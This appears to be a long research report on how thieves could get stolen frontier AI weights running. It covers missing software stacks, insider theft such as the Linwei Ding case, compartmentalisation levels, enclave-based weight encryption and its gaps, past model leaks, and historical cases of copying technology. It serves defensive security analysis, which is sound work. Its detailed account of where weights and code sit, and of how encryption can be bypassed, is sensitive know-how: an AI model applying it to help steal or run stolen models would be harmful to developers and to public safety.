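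Testing each version is affordable. Opus 5.5 cost about $0.40 per task on Liu and Han's hardest set, so a run of 445 of those tasks would cost about $180 at Anthropic's prices. Comparing two versions on that many tasks would reveal a five-point difference four times out of five. With 45 tasks, the comparison would reveal a 13-point difference only about half the time. Large faults would therefore be easy to find, but finding small ones would take more runs, which could be slow on a port without good kernels.

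A strong model can also make some of its own tools. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote programs for each game that read the board, searched for moves and checked its predictions. Thieves could ask a stolen model to write tools for their own work, once it ran well enough.

Some internal tools control the developer's own computers. Laguna's developer, for example, keeps several thousand isolated test environments running at once during training. The code that manages them would be of limited use on other machines, so a state that wanted to train the model further or use it for AI research would have to connect the model to its own systems, even if it had stolen that code. This is conventional engineering, but it could take a large team weeks or months. The state might already have such systems for its own models.

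No public study has timed any of this for an undocumented model. With a faithful port and a public scaffold, a competent team should be able to get a stolen model repairing software within days, and a few weeks of tuning would probably recover most of what the developer's scaffold adds on such work. Recovery is less certain for longer projects, because the thieves might not notice what was missing. OpenAI became suspicious of Sol's game scores partly because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. Thieves could look for similar unevenness. If the model did very well on short problems but poorly on long ones, they would have good reason to examine how the scaffold handled its memory.

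## Whether the rest of the stack can be kept from a thief

Thieves who copy the developer's code along with the weights can skip most of the rebuilding described so far. The longer delays therefore apply only if thieves get the weights without the code.

### Why the code is easier to take

According to RAND's 2024 report, the architecture is harder to protect than the weights because it is small and many employees must know it. The weights are so large that transferring them can reveal a theft. Most employees who use the weights need only the model's answers, so a developer can put them behind an interface that doesn't allow copying.

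The code for a software stack is much larger than a description of the architecture, but still tiny next to the weights. The leaked Claude Code program has 500,000 lines. At 40 characters a line, that is 20 megabytes, or 1/50,000 the size of a one-terabyte weight file. Thieves who can move a terabyte out of a company unnoticed can also move the code out, if they can reach it.

In RAND's 2026 report on know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a single training method may exist as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. Thieves need only one of these versions, so a developer can't protect the method just by locking up the code. The report lists 44 ways know-how can leak. Most apply to weights too, but six are new, mainly because people can talk about know-how. The experts RAND consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who say too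 much at a conference or a party. A company's own AI coding assistant could also reveal restricted work to unauthorized staff if it can read the whole codebase.

An employee could tell a thief about a custom layer or a prompt format in a few minutes, but nobody could recite a tokenizer with 256,000 entries or a full set of kernels, so the thief would need the files. Tacit knowledge is available only from people, but a thief can hire them, as the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel did with an engineer from its American supplier.

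### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The case of Linwei Ding shows how much one employee can take. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

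Reports of the total vary. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says a 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000 files, and Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) cites about 14,000 pages, only some of which contained trade secrets.

The trade secrets concerned the hardware and software that train and run Google's models, not the models' weights. They covered the design of Google's TPU chips and its GPU systems, a custom network card, the software through which the chips communicate and carry out tasks, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer. The software documents Ding took were about the layers beneath the inference engine.

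While he was still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes him pitching to investors in Beijing in November 2023. A Zhisuan document from that month, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, referred to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's ID card at Google several times to make it look as if he was working at the office while he was in China.

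In January 2026, a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts restored, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's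 *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Much less is known about what Zhisuan did with the files. The company developed a software platform to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. When the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan in October 2026, it said the company had taken part in or benefited from the theft of trade secrets. But the press reports describe no working system built from Google's documents, and Ding's lawyers argued at trial that there was no evidence of commercial use. The judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

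The case is therefore good evidence that an ordinary employee can take this material, but weak evidence about how much it helps a thief. Ding needed no special skill and kept uploading for about 11 months. His lawyers argued that many employees and contractors could see the documents. The jury rejected this as a defence, but it supports RAND's point about wide access.

A small start-up's failure to copy Google's supercomputer is weak evidence of how a state laboratory would fare if it already had a stolen model and thousands of chips. The TPU documents would help the laboratory least if it planned to run the model on other chips. It would also need the software for the version of the model it had stolen. Documents collected over a year might describe several versions, although data-centre software probably goes out of date more slowly than a model's settings.

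### Keeping weights and code apart

A developer can try to arrange its systems so that a single break-in yields either weights or code. It could store them separately and give different employees access to each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out a scale for this kind of separation, with each level meant to stop a stronger attacker:

- Level 2 should stop professional hackers who make a moderate effort. Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
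- Level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. The developer defines formal compartments, each with its own access list.
- Level 4 should stop most operations by leading state hackers. Encryption separates the compartments, and staff can work remotely only from approved places.
- Level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nobody with access to one of the most sensitive compartments may enter another, and some staff may have to live on site.

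The drawbacks grow rapidly as security gets stricter. The strictest separation prevents researchers from combining ideas from several parts of a model, which they often need to do. Level 5 also requires special buildings that can take years to construct, so a developer couldn't introduce it quickly after training a particularly dangerous model.

Even strict separation leaves a gap, because a server that answers requests needs the weights and working code in the same place. The table shows what thieves would probably find in different parts of a company that keeps its weights off laptops, as RAND's second security level for weights already requires.

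| Where the thieves get in | Weights | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that run the model | Yes | Engine, kernels and architecture code, perhaps only in compiled form |
| Storage for finished models or backups | Yes | Whatever the developer saved with the weights |
| The company's code repository | No | Most of the stack, in many versions |
| An engineer's laptop | No | Some code, documents and messages |

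Thieves are most likely to get only the weights if they reach only the storage, or if the developer cuts them off before they can look for anything else. If they reach the servers, they probably get enough software to run the model. Compiled code is hard to read and works only on similar chips, but thieves who port it to other chips can check their version against the working original. They might still miss the scaffolds and internal tools, because these can run on other machines.

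*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years, rates the security of weights and secrets separately. A developer reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of that strength from stealing them within two months. For secrets, the attacker must get no more than one kilobyte of the ten most useful that the developer produced in the past month.

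Dean thinks secrets are much harder to defend than weights. He compares moving one kilobyte a month with moving two terabytes and calls the difference a factor of about a million, though his figures give two billion. He expects the leading American developer to reach the highest security level for weights around the end of 2027 and for secrets in 2028.

He also estimates how many employees could pass secrets on. He put the number with broad access at about 1,000 in the leading American company and assumed that 0.5% of them leak to a rival state, willingly or under pressure. He says that rate is roughly consistent with the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If each of n employees independently has a chance r of leaking, the chance that at least one of them does is:

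1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Employees with access | Chance of at least one leak at a rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 10 | 5% |

The figure for ten people is probably too low, because a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on those ten. Still, the calculation suggests that separation helps most when very few people know a secret. A developer might be able to restrict the formula of one unusual layer to so few people, but it would struggle to do the same for a whole software stack, which many engineers have to maintain. Dean expects access to recent secrets to narrow to about 100 people by the end of 2027, but only because AI systems would be doing much of the research by then.

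These are informed guesses from April 2025, and they concern the newest research ideas more than the code that runs an existing model. A thief could learn those ideas and still lack the tokenizer. But Dean's ranking fits RAND's reasoning, and together they make theft of the weights alone look like the less common case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. Thieves who could beat the defences around that developer's weights would face much weaker ones around its know-how.

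### Locking the weights to a key

So far the missing software has been an accidental obstacle, because the developer wrote it to run the model. A developer can also deliberately tie the weights to a secret key, so that a copy is useless without the key even to someone who has all the code.

The most developed way to do this is to encrypt the model and let only approved hardware decrypt it. Chips can't yet calculate on encrypted numbers fast enough to run a large model, so the weights must be readable somewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design that limits where this happens:

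1. The developer encrypts the weights and architecture, and puts the encrypted files in ordinary storage.
2. A server starts a small program in an enclave, a protected area whose memory even the server's operating system can't read. The hardware also switches off debugging tools there.
3. The hardware signs a statement of exactly which program is running in the enclave. This is called attestation.
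4. A separate key service checks the statement. If the program is an approved one, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only that enclave can open.
5. The program decrypts the model inside the enclave and runs it.

Thieves who copied the files from storage would get the architecture and the weights in a form they couldn't read. Extra engineers would not help them read the files, though they would help replace a missing kernel. For the models that most need protection, RAND's top two security levels also require that the enclave resist physical tampering, that the key originate inside it and stay there, and that someone audit and sign the program in advance.

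The design requires the developer's staff to keep the enclave program small, check every outside component and ideally build the program in a way that others can reproduce exactly. The audits could slow the constant tuning that makes inference cheap. Faults would also be harder to trace, because engineers could not freely inspect a running model. Anthropic's engineers had trouble finding the compiler bug in Claude's service even with debugging tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not measure how much the protection slows a model down.

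The protection applies only while the model is answering requests, not during training or research, and an unencrypted backup would defeat it. This weakness is greater for an unreleased model, because researchers may still be training and testing it on machines that hold readable copies. The paper suggests destroying those copies once the encrypted version is ready or, for the most dangerous models, training inside protected hardware as well.

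Other limits remain after release. Anyone who can change the rules of the key service can give themselves access, and the hardware may have flaws. Nvidia's H100 has built-in support for enclaves, but the paper doesn't cover the links between chips, and a frontier model needs many chips working together. Thieves could also keep an encrypted copy in case the key leaks years later. By then the model would probably have lost its lead, though it might still be dangerous.

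Researchers have also proposed training a network so that it works properly only with a secret key. For example, the key might determine which values inside the network change sign. The network learns with those changes in place, so anyone who runs it without them gets poor answers. The developer could then leave the weights unencrypted, but it would have to choose the key before training and make sure the changes did not reduce the model's accuracy.

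The key would also have to be available wherever the model ran, so without protected hardware, thieves who broke into a server might find it next to the weights. Encryption protects a stored file better, because an encrypted file looks random without the key, whereas the weights of a keyed network still contain everything it has learned. For a frontier language model, encryption also looks more practical, since it works on a model that has already been trained.

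### Secret designs and secret keys

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learned how it worked. Engineers now apply his principle to security in general. A system's security should depend on a key, which its owner can change, rather than on a secret design.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that everyone can read the enclave program, and they warn against putting any of the developer's secrets in it because outsiders could extract them. A thief who knew the whole design would still need the key.

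A custom architecture fails Kerckhoffs's test because hundreds of people may know it, and the developer can't change it after a leak without training a new model. The same is true of the tokenizer, because the model has learned what each token number means. By contrast, a developer that discovers that an encryption key has leaked can re-encrypt its files with a new one, which protects the copies thieves have not yet taken.

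Kerckhoffs's principle rules out relying on a secret design, but a developer that has encrypted its weights loses nothing by also keeping its architecture private. If the encryption fails, thieves may still need weeks or months to get the model working, and that delay is valuable when open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. Keeping the architecture private also takes little extra effort, since developers already keep most of their code private for commercial reasons.

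Nobody can tell in advance how long keeping the software secret will delay a thief. A developer might count on a three-month delay without knowing that an employee had copied the relevant code the year before. So secrecy is more useful as a second line of defence than as a reason to spend less on protecting the weights.

Giving a model an unusual design to slow thieves down would not be worth the effort for most developers. Their engineers would have to write the kernels and engine support that public software provides for conventional designs, and do so again for every new chip. A thief could avoid most of that work by obtaining one copy of the code.

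## AI models run outside their developers' systems

As of late October 2026, no frontier laboratory or government had publicly confirmed the theft of an unreleased model's weights. One may still have happened, since a state that succeeded would have no reason to announce it and the victim might not know. Estimates of how long a thief would need to get such a model running therefore have to rely on cases that only partly resemble a theft of this kind. Several smaller models have leaked, and outsiders ran some of them within days. Developers have also installed frontier models on other organisations' machines.

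### Four leaks

| Leak | What got out | Code | Design | Parameters | Time until outsiders ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image models, October 2022 | Weights, development code and server software | Leaked with the weights | Modified version of a public model | About 1 billion | Days |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights in four sizes | Already public | Conventional and published | 7 to 65 billion | Days |
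| Mistral's Miqu, January 2024 | One compressed model | Public engines could run it | Same as Meta's Llama 2 | 70 billion | Days at most |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025 | A configuration file and, briefly, whole repositories | Published at release | Mixture of experts | 21 and 117 billion | No reliable date before the official release |

NovelAI's models leaked with the most software. In a takedown notice to GitHub, Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, complained that a user was distributing its model, its development code and a piece of its server software called hydra. The user's project had "lowvram" in its name, which suggests that someone had adapted the model to graphics cards with little memory. Outsiders could probably have run the models without most of this code, because NovelAI had built them on Stable Diffusion, whose weights and code were public. Hobbyists already had programs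 that needed only small changes to load the leaked files.

They could also compare their results with the original's, because anyone could pay to use NovelAI's service. An image model given the same starting random noise, request and settings should draw nearly the same picture each time. Users based a check on this and called it the Hello Asuka test, after a cartoon character. If their picture differed from the reference picture, they knew a setting was wrong, even if the picture looked good.

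The test appears in the title of a Hugging Face thread, *anything-v3.0 DMCA*, where commenters mainly dispute whether another image model, Anything V3, contained NovelAI's leaked weights. One commenter claims that Anything V3's publisher admitted to copyright infringement. If that is right, outsiders built on the leaked weights as well as running them.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running them but gave the weights only to researchers and organisations that it approved case by case. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that soon after Meta began accepting applications, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the entire package. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. By the following week, 4chan members claimed to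 be running LLaMA on their own machines.

Those claims are hard to check, and having the files did not prove that someone could run them. On 6 March a reporter for The Verge asked the programmer shawwn, who later posted a transcript of the interview, whether he had got LLaMA running or had only repackaged the download. Volunteers removed any doubt that people could run the files when they released llama.cpp that month and used it to run the smaller models on laptops.

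LLaMA's users also had little to rebuild. Meta had trained the model only to continue text, so it had no chat format or scaffold. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest version takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one good consumer graphics card. The largest takes up 130 gigabytes and needs two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each.

Miqu took even less work to run. A user called Miqu Dev uploaded it to Hugging Face around 28 January 2024, according to *Where does Miqu come from?* (Gao, 2024). Existing programs could open the files immediately because the model used Llama 2's design and the files were in GGUF, a format that stores the tokenizer with the weights. Users soon suspected that the model came from Mistral, partly because of its prompt format.

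Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this within days. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had made the model from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was quantized and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak but doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

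The leaked model still performed well after quantization. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most early community tests. On one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. But the testers didn't have the unquantized original, so they couldn't measure how much ability the model had lost through quantization.

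The gpt-oss models leaked while OpenAI was preparing to publish them. Developers noticed repositories with names such as "gpt-oss-120b" under accounts whose members included OpenAI staff. Someone deleted the repositories, but a configuration file had already spread, according to TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent*. OpenAI released the models on 5 August, with documentation and working code. Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) notes that the larger model fits on a single H100.

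Anyone who had saved the weights would have had them only a few days before everyone else, so the leak is not a useful measure of how long a port takes without help. OpenAI used the leak to advertise the model. *Introducing gpt-oss* includes an example in which a user mentions that details have leaked online and asks the model to work out how many experts it has in each layer.

### Why leaked models were easy to run

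These models are unrepresentative of the ones a state would most want to steal. They were small, most had a known design, and code for running them was available. Mistral Large 4 has 15 times as many parameters as Miqu and nine times as many as the larger gpt-oss model, and closed frontier models may be larger still. A hobbyist could try LLaMA on a home computer, but a one-terabyte model needs a server full of data-centre chips just to test whether the port works.

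The way these models leaked also made them more likely to be easy to run elsewhere. LLaMA and Miqu leaked after their developers had given copies to other people. Before sharing copies, a developer must make the model run on other people's machines and provide a tokenizer and usable instructions. Meta and Mistral had therefore done much of the porting before the leaks, and OpenAI was doing the same with gpt-oss. A model that only its developer's staff use may never have been prepared this way.

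NovelAI's models are the only ones of the four that outsiders got from the company's own systems rather than from a recipient. The development code leaked too, and the company had started from a public model. None of the four leaks involved thieves who had only the weights of an unfamiliar model.

A publicly leaked model is also likely to be running sooner because many people try. If 500 hobbyists work independently, and each has only a 1% chance of getting the model running within three days, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. That person can then post instructions for the others. The "days" in the table are therefore the time taken by the fastest of many people.

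Thieves working in secret would have only one team and could not post their error messages on a forum for help. A state laboratory would have better engineers and far more chips than the hobbyists, which could more than make up for these disadvantages. The effect of either difference can't be measured from the leaks, because the hobbyists were working on models that were already easy to run.

The known cases are also mostly those in which someone wanted publicity and the files worked. If someone posted a weight file that nobody could run, few people would hear about it, and some would dismiss it as a fake. Thieves who ran a stolen model and kept quiet would not appear in the record either.

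Once a working copy is public, later users could start from it, so the time needed to get the first copy working no longer protects the model. Anlatan wrote in its takedown notice that it had caught the same user distributing its model for the second time. Anthropic had GitHub remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of the leaked Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, but a rewritten version stayed available.

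### What outsiders obtained in 2026

Anthropic says that no weights were exposed in several incidents at the company in 2026 that might sound like thefts of weights. In March, draft blog posts about Claude Mythos, a model it had not yet released, became public. The drafts described "dramatically higher scores on tests" than those of any earlier model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Such documents could give thieves a rough idea of how well a stolen copy should perform, but not how to run it.

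The Claude Code leak a few days later gave outsiders a scaffold but no model. In October, intruders reached some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through another company's business software. Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off their access the same day and said they had not accessed source code, weights or users' messages.

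In April a group used Mythos without copying it. TechYes' *Anthropic mythos unauthorized users access security* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the group gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced a limited release to selected companies. Its members belonged to a channel on the chat service Discord for finding information about unreleased models. They guessed Mythos's online location from the formats of Anthropic's other models, which they knew from a data breach at another company, Mercor. They then used Mythos regularly through a vendor's environment.

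The group did not have to port anything, because the software was already running. But Anthropic or its vendor could end the access at any time and could potentially see what the group asked. Thieves with the weights would have to rebuild or steal the software, but the developer could not switch off their copy. Unauthorized access might be enough for someone who needs only a few answers.

One uploader does claim to have Anthropic's weights. On Hugging Face, burner22, in *numbat*, describes an unfinished model from Anthropic's next major training run, with about 14 trillion parameters. The claim is unverified, and the evidence for it is weak:

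- The name supposedly comes from a comment in the leaked Claude Code, which anyone who read that code could have copied.
- The design combines Gated DeltaNet with other published techniques, so an outsider could have invented the description.
- The numbers in the files are consistent with one another, but a forger could generate meaningless numbers in the right format.
- The page's list of files includes only the first of 772 weight files, about 0.1% of the total, with a promise that the rest will follow.

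The stated size of 7.72 terabytes is about right for 14 trillion parameters at four bits each, plus the scaling factors that the format requires. This makes the description technically competent, but does not show that it is genuine. A model that outsiders could run and that behaved like a frontier model would be much better evidence, but nobody could establish that behavior from one file.

The upload includes a tokenizer, a configuration file and architecture code, so even if the claim were true, it would not be an example of thieves rebuilding a model from weights alone. The uploader says that Anthropic's staff used different software, written for Amazon's Trainium chips, and describes the included code as a port that has a place for every tensor. That would show that the tensors' names and sizes match the code, but they could also match code that contains a wrong formula.

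Running it would also be expensive. Seven servers with eight H200 chips each would hold the weights and leave only about 176 gigabytes of memory for users' text. The uploader says the model has not had the later training that makes a model follow instructions, so whoever ran it would have to do that training too.

When Anthropic filed to go public in October, it disclosed that it had delayed training a new frontier base model to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the pause lasted more than a month and that Anthropic warned such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

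### Transfers with the developer's help

Authorized transfers have involved larger and more secret models than the leaks did. In 2025 OpenAI provided one of its reasoning models for Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. Google offers Gemini on servers that customers keep in their own buildings. Google develops Gemini on its own TPU chips, but these customers can run it on Nvidia chips, so Google has evidently made a version for that hardware.

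Neither transfer gives a good estimate of how long a port takes. The time between an agreement and the first use of a model can include contracts, security approvals and the delivery of machines, and the developers have not published how long the engineering took. The developers also had the people who wrote the original software. Thieves with all of the code but none of those people would be at a disadvantage, though they could skip the contracts and approvals.

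A company can run a model without knowing how its developer made it, as Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI show. In autumn 2024, Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest backer and already offered OpenAI's models to customers, wanted more documentation of o1 than OpenAI had given it. The dispute became public the following March. It seems to have concerned how OpenAI had got o1 to reason before answering, knowledge that would help Microsoft build its own models more than it would help it run o1.

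The dispute is therefore weak evidence that missing documentation delays use of a stolen model. It is better evidence that thieves might not learn how to train a successor from the finished model, since even a close partner with lawful access might not. The fault in Azure's gpt-oss service is more informative about ordinary use, because it arose even though Microsoft had OpenAI's documentation.

The leaks and transfers can be sorted by how much the recipients had to work out:

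| | Code or help from the developer | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Published or closely related design | NovelAI and LLaMA, within days | Miqu, within days at most |
| Unpublished design | OpenAI's model at Los Alamos and Gemini on customers' servers, engineering time unknown | No confirmed public case |

These cases indicate that a conventional model can run elsewhere within days, even without its developer's cooperation, and that a closed frontier model can run on another organisation's machines if its developer prepares the software. Closed frontier models are therefore not permanently tied to the company that trained them. The cases don't show how long thieves would need to run a model with an unpublished design if they had neither the code nor any help. Volunteers' ports of released models don't show this either, because the volunteers had a description of the design.

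Authorized transfers can also make later thefts easier. To install a model on a customer's servers, the developer has to package the weights with software that runs outside its own data centres. Thieves who copied that package could skip much of the porting work, unless the developer had tied it to protected hardware. LLaMA and Miqu both leaked from people who had received copies. An unreleased model is less exposed to this risk because its developer may not yet have packaged it for anyone else.

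## What older cases of stolen technology show

Thieves who have only the weights of a model with an unfamiliar design have closer parallels outside AI, where people have often tried to use inventions they had incomplete information about. Some of those attempts took years even with detailed plans, while others succeeded within weeks.

### Lasers built from articles

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Other laboratories soon wanted their own. The equipment usually cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

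In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser. Several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but he found nobody who had succeeded. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed. The group could not explain why and gave up.

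In a Physics Today *Q&A*, Collins describes a common mistake in building a laser. A circuit diagram showed that a wire joined a heavy capacitor to the top electrode, but not that the wire had to be short. People who had seen a working laser used a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, while those who had only the diagram put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire stopped their laser from working.

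Collins calls such know-how tacit knowledge, and even the experienced laboratories had only part of it. One of them gave others a formula for the shape of the electrodes and led them to think the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory could not make the electrodes. But a second British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing this information would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. However, the universities saw each other as competitors, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering anything.

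Thieves with a written description of a model's architecture could be in much the same position as someone with the circuit diagram. Outsiders had a paper on Gemma, but they still needed the code to settle details of rounding and scaling. The laser builders could also tell immediately that they had failed, but that didn't help them find the cause. Thieves could make more attempts, because changing one operation in a program and running it again takes minutes, whereas rebuilding part of a laser can take days or weeks.

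Missing know-how can delay even experts for much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western physicists could not repeat them for about 20 years, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge. One difficulty was finding a support for the crystal that absorbed no energy.

### Bombs built from plans

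The best-documented attempts to copy a large, secret project involve nuclear weapons. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints a study by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, based on historical records and interviews with American weapons designers. They distinguish tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy in documents or "computer files" (quoted in *Learning to build the bomb*, Physics Today). People who lack tacit knowledge must learn it from someone who has it or re-create it. They see no reason in principle why re-creating it should be easier than creating it the first time.

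Before the American project began in earnest, some leading physicists thought designing an atomic bomb would be easy once they had the nuclear material. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 43 people. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the increase came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but much of it came from engineering problems that nobody had expected.

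Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, supplied a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. The leaders of the Soviet project received his documents in the second half of 1945 and decided to copy the American design because that seemed safer than using their own. They tested the copy four years later, in 1949, having taken slightly longer than the original American project.

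Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the number of experiments. He had asked for 70 people for the first design laboratory, and officials questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. According to MacKenzie, the most troublesome problems were in engineering and production, and the project had to bring in senior engineers to solve them.

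Britain had plans and also more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and who helped to write a manual from memory after the war. Even so, it took five years to produce its first bomb, from 1947 to 1952. An early plan had provided for fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British scientists had seen much but not all of the work at Los Alamos. For example, they knew what some plutonium parts should be like but not how to make them.

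Even laboratories in the same country can have difficulty using each other's knowledge. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its cleared staff could read Los Alamos documents but chose to try new designs. Their first two tests failed in 1953, and they had no success until March 1955. MacKenzie also relays reports that Pakistan took several years to master one part of a bomb, despite working from a design that China had already tested.

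These durations don't show how long missing know-how delays a copy. Every programme except Livermore also had to produce its own nuclear material, and the programmes differed in money, urgency and skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi say this rules out estimating how many months or years it takes to design a bomb. They also acknowledge that some of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing and so had a reason to stress the importance of experience.

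The step from atomic to hydrogen bombs seems to have depended less on tacit knowledge. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb seven years after its first atomic bomb, while China took three years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five and France eight. Experience with one difficult technology can therefore make the next one easier to learn, which matters for a laboratory that has already trained its own language models.

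Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but makes it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. He also points out that knowing a bomb was possible gave later programmes an important advantage over the first. Thieves would similarly know that a stolen model had worked for its developer, so they would have good reason to keep looking for a fault if it didn't work for them.

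Four or five years would be a bad forecast of how long it takes to port a stolen model. The weights are already finished, but engineers with bomb plans still had to make the bomb and build an industry to supply its special materials and precise parts. Thieves with a model can buy or rent chips, and once they have written the missing software correctly, they can copy it to as many machines as they like.

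These cases are useful mainly as a warning about forecasts. Los Alamos's planners greatly underestimated the practical work of building an atomic bomb, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, overestimated the work the Soviet project would need. Houghton, a historian of intelligence, says Groves assumed that the Soviet Union would do everything exactly as the Americans had. A developer could make the same mistake by estimating how long thieves would need to rebuild its software stack. The thieves need only software that runs the model well enough for their purpose, and much of that software is public.

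### What the copier already knows

The same documents can be very useful to one organisation and almost useless to another. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on how much related knowledge the firm already has.

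Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that modern weapons demand so much of this knowledge that copying them no longer saves much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. China has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters, although computers and global trade should have made information easier to obtain. They attribute this to the growing complexity of the weapons. In War on the Rocks, they write that extremely small mistakes can make a whole aircraft fail or leave it vulnerable to enemy defences.

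The argument about copying aircraft applies only partly to a stolen model. A manufacturer copying an aircraft has to make every part again, and each new part can differ slightly from the original. A copied weight file has the same numbers as the original, so imperfections can enter only through the software and chips. Small errors in either usually make the model worse rather than useless.

Absorptive capacity matters more, because thieves differ widely in what they already know. A state laboratory that trains large models has engineers who have written attention layers, tuned kernels and connected a model to tools. They would be familiar with many of the details missing from a stolen model. An intelligence agency or criminal group without such engineers could struggle with even routine work on the same file. Linwei Ding's small start-up may have had this problem with Google's documents.

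### Two Soviet copies of American machines

The Soviet Tu-4 bomber is probably the most famous copy of an entire machine. Between July and November 1944, three American B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy the B-29. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart and kept another for reference.

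The Soviet copy of the B-29 first flew in May 1947, about 23 months after the order to build it. Boeing had taken about as long to get from its prototype contract to the B-29's first flight, though it had worked on earlier designs before the contract. The Soviet effort involved about 900 factories and institutes and eventually produced nearly 850 aircraft.

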